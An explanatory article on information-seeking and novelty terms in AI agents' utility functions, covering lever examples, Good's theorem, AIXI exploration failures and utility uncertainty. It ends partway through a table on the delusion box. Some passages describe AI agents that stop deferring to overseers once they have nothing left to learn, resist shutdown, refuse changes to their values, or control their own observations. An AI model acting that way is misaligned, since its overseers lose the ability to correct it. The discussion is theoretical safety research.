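# Information-Seeking and Novelty Preference in the Utility Functions of AI Agents

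## What it means for an agent to value knowing the consequences of its actions

An AI agent is a system that chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. Its designers can express its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most utility functions concern what happens in the world, such as points scored in a game or parcels delivered to the right door. A utility function can also include a knowledge term, which depends on what the agent knows or can predict. Depending on how this term is defined, the agent may prefer actions whose consequences it can predict or actions whose consequences are uncertain to it.

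Some designers add a term for information or novelty to an agent's score, while others may want to subtract it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a common worry is that the program explores too little. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes work that treats curiosity as a drive to maximise expected information gain, roughly how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. In AI safety, unfamiliar behaviour is a possible hazard. A project on AI agents that do not maximise, *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, lists the novelty of behaviours among generic criteria that might make advanced AI safer in many settings, presumably as something to keep low.

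An agent can seek information without having a knowledge term in its utility function. One that cares only about delivering parcels will still consult a map when the map helps, and the map's worth to it is the instrumental value of information. Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, compare a child who does homework to get a good job later with one who does it for the pleasure of discovery. A knowledge term gives an agent a reason like the second child's. The agent will give up some payoff to gain knowledge, or to avoid it, even if the knowledge can never affect a later choice.

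### The agent and its beliefs

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter set out a very general form of the standard model. The agent and environment take turns, with the agent sending an action *a* and the environment returning a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and possibly a reward. The history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses the same loop, and the agent's only task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards. Aslanides and colleagues allow any utility function *u(h)* over histories, with ordinary reward as the special case in which *u* returns the latest reward.

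Utility is defined over histories because the agent has to infer the state of the world from its percepts. A utility function defined this way can also include terms for the agent's knowledge. The agent computes its beliefs from the history, so a number that depends on those beliefs is also a function of the history.

The beliefs take the form of probabilities over world-models. A world-model ν is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each percept after each action, and the agent assigns it a weight w(ν), its probability that ν is the true one. To predict the next percept, the agent averages over its world-models:

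ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | h, a)

When the percept arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute its posterior, multiplying each world-model's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that model assigned to the percept divided by the weighted average across all models. Models that assigned the percept an above-average probability gain weight, and those that assigned it zero probability are eliminated. The agent then follows the plan with the highest expected utility, summed over future steps and usually discounted for delay. With only one action left, expected utility is the average utility of the possible percepts, weighted by their probabilities under ξ.

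An example with three levers can show how the different knowledge terms work. The agent may pull one lever, once. The known lever always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent knows this. The untried lever gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The coin lever gives 1 or 0 at random on each pull, and the agent knows the odds are even.

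The agent therefore holds two world-models, which make different predictions about the untried lever and the same predictions about everything else. Suppose it pulls the untried lever and receives 1. The world-model that predicted this had weight ½ and gave the percept probability 1, while the average prediction was ½, so its new weight is (½ × 1) / ½ = 1. The other world-model's weight falls to 0. If the agent instead pulls the coin lever and receives 1, neither weight changes, because both world-models gave that percept probability ½, and so the average was also ½. The agent learns nothing from this percept, even though it could not predict it.

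The known lever and the coin lever are both familiar options in this sense, because the world-model determines their consequences apart from known randomness. Only the untried lever is unfamiliar, since the agent's plausible world-models disagree about its consequences.

### Entropy, surprise and information gain

The surprise of a percept is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it, −log₂ ξ(e), measured in bits. A certain event has a surprise of 0 bits, an event with probability ½ has 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/1,024 has 10. Other definitions exist. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, collect 18 from neuroscience and psychology, and call this one Shannon surprise. If the agent averages surprise over the percepts that an action might bring, it gets the predictive entropy of the action:

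H(e) = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

Predictive entropy is 0 bits for the known lever and 1 bit for each of the others, so it cannot tell the untried lever from the coin lever. To separate them, one splits the entropy in two:

H(e) = Σ w(ν) · H(e | ν) + I(e; ν)

The sum on the right is noise, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which world-model was true. The term I(e; ν) is the mutual information between percept and world-model, and it measures model uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers call noise aleatoric uncertainty and model uncertainty epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the split to a 1965 work on information theory by Ash. For a finite set of models, the paper calculates model uncertainty as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. For the untried lever,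 the averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each world-model predicts one outcome with certainty, so all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty. For the coin lever, the averaged prediction and the separate predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the model uncertainty is zero. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that the mutual information is large when the hypotheses predict different things and zero when they agree. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) points out that the split bears on whether to collect more data, since more data will do little to reduce uncertainty that is mostly noise.

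Information gain measures how far a percept moves the posterior. Aslanides and colleagues define it as the fall in the entropy of the weights. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, Σ w_new · log₂(w_new / w_old). For a single percept the two can disagree even in sign. Take an agent that gives one of two world-models a probability of 0.9, and then sees something nine times likelier under the other. Its weights move to fifty-fifty. Their entropy has risen by 0.53 bits, so by the first definition the agent has lost information, while by the second it has gained 0.74 bits. Averaged over the percepts that the agent expects, however, the definitions agree. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, works through the algebra and arrives at

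expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

which is the mutual information again. The agent expects to learn from an action exactly so far as its world-models depart from their own average. On the untried lever each world-model gives probability 1 to an outcome that the average puts at ½, which makes 1 bit.

| Lever | Expected payoff | Predictive entropy | Part that is noise | Part that is model uncertainty (expected information gain) |
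|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.6 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Untried | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The direction of the divergence matters. The "Bayesian surprise" that Modirshanechi and colleagues take from earlier work is the divergence from the old weights to the new. It is infinite for the untried lever, because the pull reduces one world-model's weight from ½ to zero. An agent that added any positive multiple of it to its utility would prefer the untried lever to every finite payoff. If the divergence is taken from new to old, the same pull is worth 1 bit.

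Modirshanechi and colleagues also report an older division of surprise measures into "puzzlement", how hard an observation was to predict, and "enlightenment", how much it changed the observer's beliefs. The coin lever produces puzzlement without enlightenment. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) similarly criticizes Shannon surprise for conflating improbability with a gain in knowledge. It also criticizes Bayesian surprise because a posterior already based on much evidence hardly changes with new observations. This makes it harder to detect that a system has changed, but it is useful in a utility function because a reward for information gain fades as the agent runs out of things to learn.

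Novelty is easily confused with surprise. Aubret and colleagues use "novelty" to mean how much a stimulus contrasts with earlier experience. By the thousandth pull, the coin lever is no longer novel in any ordinary sense, but each pull still carries 1 bit of surprise.

Mutual information has been criticised as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a result that it is not at its maximum when ignorance is complete. In a variant of the levers example, suppose a lever pays 1 with some fixed probability, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The next payment has 1 bit of predictive entropy, but on average most of that uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the probability, so the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. The untried lever scores 1 bit, even though the agent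 has narrowed its possibilities down to two. The 0.28 figure correctly measures how much the agent can expect to learn from the next pull, since one pull reveals little about an unknown probability, but it is misleading as a measure of ignorance. A designer who wants to penalise ignorance should therefore not assume that a low value means the agent understands the option. The same paper also reports that existing methods for estimating mutual information in trained networks do little better than chance once real noise is present.

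The line between noise and model uncertainty also depends on which world-models the agent considers. The agent learns nothing from the coin lever because both world-models treat it as a fair coin. If the agent also gave some probability to a hidden mechanism that follows a fixed sequence, part of the same bit would count as model uncertainty, and the lever would become worth studying.

### Five utility functions and a single pull

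A knowledge term is usually combined with an ordinary goal in a weighted sum. Aubret and colleagues write the total reward as α times an intrinsic reward plus β times an extrinsic one. Here the payoff has weight 1, and each bit adds or subtracts 0.2. Because there is only one pull, the agent has no later chance to use what it learns, so knowledge affects the scores only through the knowledge term. If there were several pulls, knowledge would also have instrumental value.

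| The utility function … | Known | Untried | Coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no knowledge term | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | known |
| rewards predictability (−0.2 × predictive entropy) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | known |
| rewards surprise (+0.2 × predictive entropy) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | untried or coin |
| rewards information gain (+0.2 × expected gain) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | untried |
| penalises model uncertainty (−0.2 × mutual information) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | known |

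All five agents hold the same beliefs and plan in the same way. Published comparisons share this design. The knowledge-seeking agents of Aslanides and colleagues differ from their reward-seeking agent only in the utility function. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) computes a reward-maximising and an information-maximising utility for one foraging agent, working backward from its last step in both cases.

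Whether a knowledge term changes the choice depends on its weight. The untried lever starts 0.1 behind the known one, so a reward for surprise or information gain changes the choice once it exceeds 0.1 per bit. The two penalties change nothing at these payoffs, because the known lever is already ahead. They would matter if the known lever's payoff were lower. At 0.4, an agent without a knowledge term would pull one of the other two levers, for an expected 0.5. The agent that values predictability would stay with the known lever, which scores 0.4 against 0.3 after the penalty, and would give up 0.1 of expected payoff for certainty. The agent that penalises only model uncertainty would pull the coin lever, because its odds are known and it incurs no penalty.

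A preference for predictability is also different from ordinary risk aversion, because entropy depends on how probable the outcomes are and not on how much they matter. A lever that gave a reward of 0.59 or 0.61 with equal probability would have 1 bit of predictive entropy, like the coin lever, and would receive the same 0.2 penalty, even though its two rewards are nearly equal. Rewards for information gain have the same limitation, since an agent gets as much for a bit about something trivial as for a bit about something important.

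An agent's attraction to noise also depends on the formula for surprise. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a reward of C · (1 − P), where P is the probability of the observed event. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that 1 − P rises strictly with Shannon surprise, so an experimenter who only ranks events by how surprising they are cannot tell the two measures apart. But an agent that maximises expected utility averages over events, so the size of each surprise matters as well as its rank. A random dial with 1,024 equally likely positions yields 10 bits of Shannon surprise per spin, ten times as much as the coin lever. On the 1 − P measure, the dial yields about 0.999 and the coin lever 0.5, a ratio of only about two. An agent that rewards Shannon surprise therefore has much more reason to seek out rich sources of noise than one that rewards 1 − P.

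### Knowledge of the chosen option and knowledge of the world

The phrase "an agent that values knowing the consequences of its actions" can describe an agent that prefers actions whose consequences it already knows when it chooses. It can also describe an agent that wants to find out what its actions do. In this second sense, the utility term measures how much more the agent knows about the world after acting than before.

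These readings can favour opposite choices. An action's predictive entropy is the sum of its expected information gain, or mutual information, and noise. Because noise is never negative, the expected information gain cannot exceed the predictive entropy. An agent can therefore learn only from options that it cannot yet fully predict. A reward for knowledge of the world draws the agent towards some of these options, while a reward for knowledge of the chosen option would make it avoid them.

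Each kind of knowledge can enter the utility function with a plus or a minus sign, which gives four designs:

| | Knowledge of the chosen option | Knowledge of the world as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **The term rewards knowledge** | The agent favours familiar options. If the term measures predictability, it avoids noise as well. | The agent favours unfamiliar options that it can learn from, and is indifferent to noise. |
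| **The term penalises knowledge** | The agent favours unfamiliar options and noise alike. | The agent avoids whatever would teach it something. |

Rewarding predictability and penalising model uncertainty both belong at the top left. They treat the untried lever alike and differ only over the coin lever. Rewarding surprise belongs at the bottom left, since surprise is high exactly where the agent knows little about its chosen option. People tend to think of curiosity as love of knowledge, but a taste for surprise counts here as a penalty on knowledge because an agent pulling the coin lever gives up other reward for an outcome it cannot foresee and learns nothing from it. Rewarding information gain belongs at the top right. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that, for an agent with no other reward, such a utility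 does not count noise as information.

Three of the four designs have counterparts in Oudeyer and Kaplan's catalogue of possible motivations for robots. Their "predictive familiarity motivation" rewards smaller prediction errors, and they remark that it will typically not push an organism to explore. Their "uncertainty motivation" and "predictive novelty motivation" reward improbable events and large prediction errors, respectively. Their "information gain motivation" rewards a decrease in the robot's uncertainty about the world. The catalogue, which they do not present as complete, has no entry for an agent that accepts a loss to avoid learning. That is understandable, since researchers in the field want robots to develop, but a designer can create this fourth design by accident, with a penalty meant to make an agent cautious.

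The accident is easy to make because the cautious design and the one that avoids learning give identical scores on a single pull. Penalising model uncertainty about the chosen lever and penalising information gain both give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, because before the pull the two quantities are the same mutual information. The scores differ once the agent can learn about a lever without pulling it. Suppose the untried lever has a label that shows which kind it is, and the agent can read the label before its one pull. Half the time the label shows that the lever gives 1, and the agent pulls it; otherwise the agent pulls the known lever and gets 0.6. The expected payoff is 0.8. An agent penalised only for uncertainty about the lever it pulls reads the label, because it is then certain about that lever and keeps the full 0.8. An agent that loses 0.2 for every bit it learns ends up with 0.6, the same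 as if it had pulled the known lever without reading the label, and with any heavier penalty it would leave the label unread.

Even this difference depends on which actions the cautious agent's penalty covers. If it covers every action, including reading, then reading the label also incurs the 0.2 penalty, because the agent cannot predict the label's content. The cautious agent then has the same reason as the other agent not to read it.

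## How an agent explores when knowledge carries no reward

An agent with no knowledge term in its utility function pulls the known lever if it has one pull, but starts with the untried lever if it has two. The first pull then has an expected reward of 0.5. If the untried lever gives 1, the agent pulls it again for another 1, and if it gives 0, the agent switches to the known lever for 0.6. The two cases are equally likely, so the second pull is worth 0.8 on average. The whole plan is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling the known lever twice.

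The agent gives up 0.1 on the first pull and expects to gain 0.2 on the second, which is the instrumental value of the information. The coin lever's result has no instrumental value because it doesn't help predict the next pull, so starting with that lever yields an expected total of only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. An ordinary reward maximiser therefore ignores noise without any special design. It also ignores information it cannot use. If the known lever paid 1, the untried lever would still offer 1 bit of expected information gain, but that bit would have no instrumental value because no result could improve the second pull.

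How much the agent explores depends on how long it can use what it finds. If *p* is its probability that the untried lever pays 1, and *n* is the number of pulls, starting with the untried lever is the better plan when *p* is greater than 3 / (3 + 2*n*). With a single pull the threshold is 0.6. With two pulls it is about 0.43, and with a hundred it is below 0.015. The same agent can therefore explore readily when many pulls remain and stick to familiar options when few remain, although its utility function never changes.

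### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of decision theory: evidence that costs nothing cannot reduce a rational agent's expected utility. To see why, suppose the agent must choose an action *a* and may first look at some evidence *e*. Let U(a, e) be the expected utility of the action given that evidence. The agent's prospects are then

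without looking: max over a of Σ P(e) · U(a, e)

after looking: Σ P(e) · (max over a of U(a, e))

After looking, the agent can still choose the action that was best without looking, and it will switch only if the evidence makes another action better. Every term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term of the first. The second sum is strictly larger if some possible piece of evidence would make the agent switch to a better action. For example, reading the label on the untried lever raises the expected payoff of a single pull from 0.6 to 0.8.

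The proof relies on several assumptions, including that looking does not reduce the agent's utility. If the agent lost more than 0.2 in utility by reading the label, it would leave it unread. A knowledge term that penalises learning creates a loss of this kind, even when nothing else about reading the label reduces utility.

P(e) is also the same in both lines, so looking and acting must not change the facts in question. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits Seidenfeld with isolating the failure that arises when they do, in 2009, and Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make information harmful. For example, an insurer that learns of a customer's medical test may raise the premium. The agent must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that its later choices must agree with the plan it would make now. Its beliefs must form a single, well-behaved probability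 distribution.

An agent with imprecise probabilities violates the last of these assumptions. It considers a set of distributions and may judge each action by its lowest expected payoff across the set, a rule known as Γ-maximin. Suppose such an agent can take a safe 0.4 or bet on a fair coin that has already been tossed, which pays 1 for heads. The bet has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the agent takes it. Now suppose a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown, has also been tossed, and a light shows whether the two coins landed alike. The chance that the fair coin shows heads then equals the second coin's unknown chance of heads if they match, or one minus that chance if they differ. Either way, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected payoff of the bet is now 0 and the agent takes the safe 0.4. The free information has lowered the agent's expected payoff from 0.5 to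 0.4.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that, under this rule, information can have negative value when the agent has to act on the signal, but not when it can choose in advance to ignore the signal. The paper presents this as the one-decision counterpart of a problem that Bradley and Steele found in sequences of decisions. The result matters for AI safety because some cautious designs plan for the worst case over a set of world-models.

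Risk-weighted utility leads to a similar failure. In Lara Buchak's version, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose this function is the square, which makes the agent cautious, and the label on the untried lever is right only 80% of the time. An ordinary maximiser still gains from reading the label, because its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If the label reads "1", the risk-weighted agent will value the untried lever at 0.8² = 0.64 and pull it. Before reading, however, it values the option of reading and then choosing at only 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.55, because that option gives a 90% chance of at least 0.6 and a 40% chance of 1. It therefore prefers to take the known 0.6 without reading the label.

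### Why exploration can stop too early

Good's theorem is about the agent's own expectations, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still never find the best option if it assigns too low a probability to that option being best.

Suppose the agent pulls levers forever and gives each payoff 0.9 times the weight of the one before. It assigns the untried lever a probability of only 0.1 of paying 1. Pulling the known lever forever is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, while trying the untried lever once and then keeping the better one is worth 5.86, so the agent stays with the known lever. Those pulls give it no evidence about the untried lever, so its estimate stays at 0.1 and it makes the same choice at every later step. If the untried lever does pay 1, the agent loses 0.4 on every pull. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, make the general point that a Bayesian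 agent can fall short of optimal behavior even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive probability.

Researchers describe what this agent lacks as asymptotic optimality. Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy π from history *h* onward in the true environment, rescaled so that it stays between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the most that any policy could get from the same history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

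V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history grows.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. In the lever example the gap stays at 0.4, so the agent is not optimal in either sense.

Both definitions compare policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better from there. Aslanides therefore advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt". It still helps identify agents that may never learn what they need to know, but meeting it is not evidence that an agent is safe.

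The best-known negative result concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run exactly. AIXI gives a positive prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward, with no separate reward for gaining knowledge. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it is not, and extended the result to any prior fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

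*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) includes a small model in which an agent expects to do better by exploring at the first step than by never exploring. Once the agent has explored at step 100, however, any further exploration is so unlikely to help that it is not worth the reward the agent would give up.

Non-Bayesian agents also have trouble with exploration. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment where "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" for good. They then construct a second environment that differs only in that a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never sees a difference or finds the reward. Its value is at most ½, while the best policy would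 get at least ¾. So no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments when the discount function is computable.

Their proof assumes that the history fully determines the agent's next action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, dropped this assumption by using an agent that explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more. Its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

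### A prior that keeps the agent in one policy

Orseau's result leaves open how badly a universal agent can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that with an unlucky or malicious choice of prior, AIXI can do almost arbitrarily badly. Their construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy π, such as "always pull the known lever", and any ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is a weighted average over all the environments AIXI considers. They then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior puts almost all its weight on ν:

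ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The weights do not add up to 1, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters. ν and ξ give every percept the same probability as long as the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio, and the probability the agent assigns to ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that any deviation leads to permanent zero reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if the expected reward under ξ were the maximum, deviating would be worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The agent follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.1. The known lever yields 0.6, far above that threshold, but a lever that yields 0.2 would also be enough to keep the agent on π. The agent might try something else only when it expects close to zero reward from π.

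Under the dogmatic prior, valuing the future more does not make an agent more willing to explore, because the feared loss lasts forever and grows along with the possible gain. In the earlier example, a more patient agent would have pulled the untried lever, because a bad result would have wasted only one pull.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to the difference between acting and predicting. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it never takes. The dogmatic prior's false belief is about those untaken actions, so AIXI's experience doesn't correct it. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, good or bad, and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI performs within that margin of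 the policy in every environment.

The construction has to be built around a chosen policy, so it doesn't show that a typical prior makes AIXI dogmatic. But assigning positive probability to every computable environment is not enough to guarantee good behaviour. Someone would also have to show that the particular prior is reasonable. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of prior.

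The known remedies change how the agent chooses, and need not make knowledge one of its goals. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value converges to that of the best policy. A Thompson-sampling agent draws a world-model from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. If it assigns probability 0.1 to the untried lever paying 1, about one draw in ten will send it to that lever, and a single pull will show whether the lever pays 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends the same method for AIXI's failure to converge. Sunehag and Hutter use optimism instead, and prove that their agents are asymptotically optimal for any finite class of environments. An optimistic agent would assume that the untried lever pays 1 until it saw otherwise.

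By the agent's own beliefs, these methods lower expected value. Trying the untried lever had an expected value of 5.86, compared with 6 for the known lever, and if the probability of 0.1 is well founded, the known lever is the right choice nine times in ten. Whether AIXI's behaviour is a defect depends on how far one trusts its prior. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, AIXI may decide that further exploration "is not worth the risk", which may be a sound decision in a dangerous environment.

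### Uncertainty about the utility function

So far the agent has known its utility function and has been unsure only about the world. Some AI safety proposals also make the agent unsure of its utility function, in the hope that it will act cautiously and consult people. Michael Cohen pointed out a gap in this reasoning in a forum post from about 2019, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. If the agent does not expect any future observation to change its beliefs about which utility function is right, it maximizes the probability-weighted average of the candidates. That average is itself a utility function, so the agent pursues it as firmly as it would any other.

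Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, on which it will break a vase, or a long one. The short route is worth 1 if the owner does not care about the vase and −0.5 if the owner does, and the robot considers both equally likely. The long route is worth 0.2 in either case. The short route has an expected value of 0.25, so a robot that cannot find out more breaks the vase despite its uncertainty. If it can ask the owner first, it will take the short route when the owner does not care and the long one when the owner does, which raises the expected value to 0.6. It therefore has a reason to ask as long as asking reduces its payoff by less than 0.35. The robot is equally uncertain in both versions and behaves differently only because it can get an answer.

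Cohen therefore suggested that people who rely on utility uncertainty should think instead about expected information gain, measured by how much the agent expects its beliefs about the utility function to change over the next *m* steps. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that has just started usually has a lot of both. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn. Shah used the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change to the code, which replaces a single known reward function with a distribution over reward functions.

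A reader of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* asked whether the agent would need a deeper goal of discovering its real utility function to have a reason to learn. Another reader replied that it would not. The agent can plan as if someone had drawn one utility function at random from its prior and would use that function to score it. Finding out which function was drawn then helps the agent score well.

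Caution that depends on expected learning may not last. Cohen wrote that the information an agent expects to gain while following its own policy goes to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited is about the limit and gives no rate. Cohen then said that the sum over all time steps is probably finite, which would make the gain at step *t* shrink faster than 1/*t*. A finite sum does not guarantee that rate, since large gains could still occur at increasingly rare steps, but it does limit how much the agent can expect to learn in total.

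Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, linked to two earlier explorations of utility uncertainty as a safety measure and did not find them very promising. One concerned the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can from its overseers no longer has any reason to defer to them. Shah did not find this problem compelling and had two other objections. It is hard to build a distribution over utility functions that is sure to include the true one. It is also hard to make the agent interpret its observations correctly, because the designer stipulates the probability of an observation given a utility function, and no fact about the world determines it. If both problems somehow disappeared, Shah would be content for the agent to maximise expected utility, even though it would resist being shut down.

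Cohen was less pessimistic about the evidence, but added the condition that the agent must have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it has little left to learn. Shah thought that requiring it to identify the best policy would be too strict, since a household robot can be useful without finding the ideal cleaning schedule. The lever results show that a condition like Cohen's is necessary, because an agent can stop asking questions while it is still wrong if it believes another question is not worth asking.

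### Whether a capable mind needs a curiosity drive

A capable AI might not need to value knowledge for itself if its ordinary goals already give it reasons to investigate. Nate Soares argues for this view in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Soares distinguishes between curiosity as something people enjoy and care about, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as a set of behaviours that help to make sense of the world. An AI with difficult goals will probably need the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and investigating them until it can explain them, but this does not imply that it will care about curiosity as people do.

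*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a mind without curiosity could still look for unexpected discoveries. An obvious objection is that curious people sometimes find treasure by digging in an odd patch of dirt for no reason, when no calculation would have told them to dig. The essay's answer is that a mind could study such cases, form the general idea of information that turns out useful for unobvious reasons, and set aside some effort for finding it. It could investigate strange noises every time and discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort.

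The essay also imagines a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying different kinds, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. It behaves like the two-pull agent on a larger scale. While it is exploring, an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that values novelty.

Theoretical results on AIXI show that even a perfect calculation of the value of information is only as good as the prior behind it. An agent that relies on this calculation may therefore miss things that a more exploratory agent would find. The remedies change how the agent chooses actions, but they don't require it to value knowledge for its own sake.

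*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, treats curiosity as a capability like any other, which a system learns if it raises reward. A longer version of the argument, in a comment under Soares's post, lists the conditions under which curiosity does so. The environment must be unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless, and the learner must be able to remember and use its discoveries for long enough to make exploring worthwhile. A fleet of robots that share their experience may not need curious members. In a population-level version of Thompson sampling, each robot could commit to a single hypothesis drawn at random from the fleet's shared posterior, and the others would learn from its success or destruction.

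The main reply is that people will probably build curiosity into such minds in order to train them. One commenter under Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could work out through planning when to behave curiously, but asks how it would become superintelligent in the first place. The commenter argues that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default because these drives are an effective supplement to a learner's reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms, similarly expects programmers to write a curiosity term into the reward function by hand, as some already do, because a learner in a complex environment probably cannot train successfully without one. Byrnes also considers this bad for alignment, since an AI that wants to satisfy its curiosity may do so at the expense of what people value.

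Byrnes nevertheless agrees with Soares that a sufficiently intelligent AI could look for information because it is useful, just as a person can read a dull book to get something done even when their curiosity draws them away from it. The AI's designers could plausibly turn off the curiosity term without making it less capable. Byrnes compares the term to a built-in drive to protect one's queen in chess, which a strong program does not need because it can learn from experience when the queen is worth protecting.

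It is still disputed whether a curiosity reward used in training leaves a lasting preference for knowledge. Byrnes's essay *we need a field of reward function design* describes the reward function as a tiny part of the source code with a massive influence on what the AI ends up doing. In the comments, Byrnes warns against equating a reward function with an agent's goals. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* concedes that language models may get some useful strategies mixed into their final values, as happened with people, but suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

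That suggestion fits poorly with another argument in the same essay. An AI that wants only titanium cubes will refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that had come to value discovery for its own sake would refuse to give up that value. An AI would replace its curiosity only if that curiosity had been a habit that served other goals.

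## Rewarding accurate prediction

A designer who wants an AI agent to stick to familiar actions might give it utility for correctly predicting their results. In the simplest version, the agent gets 1 for correctly predicting the next percept and 0 otherwise. For a single pull, its expected utility is 1 from the known lever and ½ from each of the other two, which have two equally likely results. Another version gives the agent utility equal to minus the surprise of each percept, which on average amounts to the penalty on predictive entropy described earlier.

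Such an agent can have a reason to learn when it has many pulls. Suppose it has ten pulls and can choose only between the untried lever and the coin lever. It expects 9.5 correct predictions from the untried lever, because one pull shows what that lever always does, and 5 from the coin lever. If the known lever is also available, the agent can make ten correct predictions without learning anything, so it never pulls the other two.

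### The delusion box

An agent that can control its own observations has an even easier way to predict them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what four kinds of agent would do with this control. All four are variants of AIXI, with different utility functions and different weights for future steps. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments that fit the history *h*.

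| Agent | Utility after history *h* | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next *m* steps, equally |
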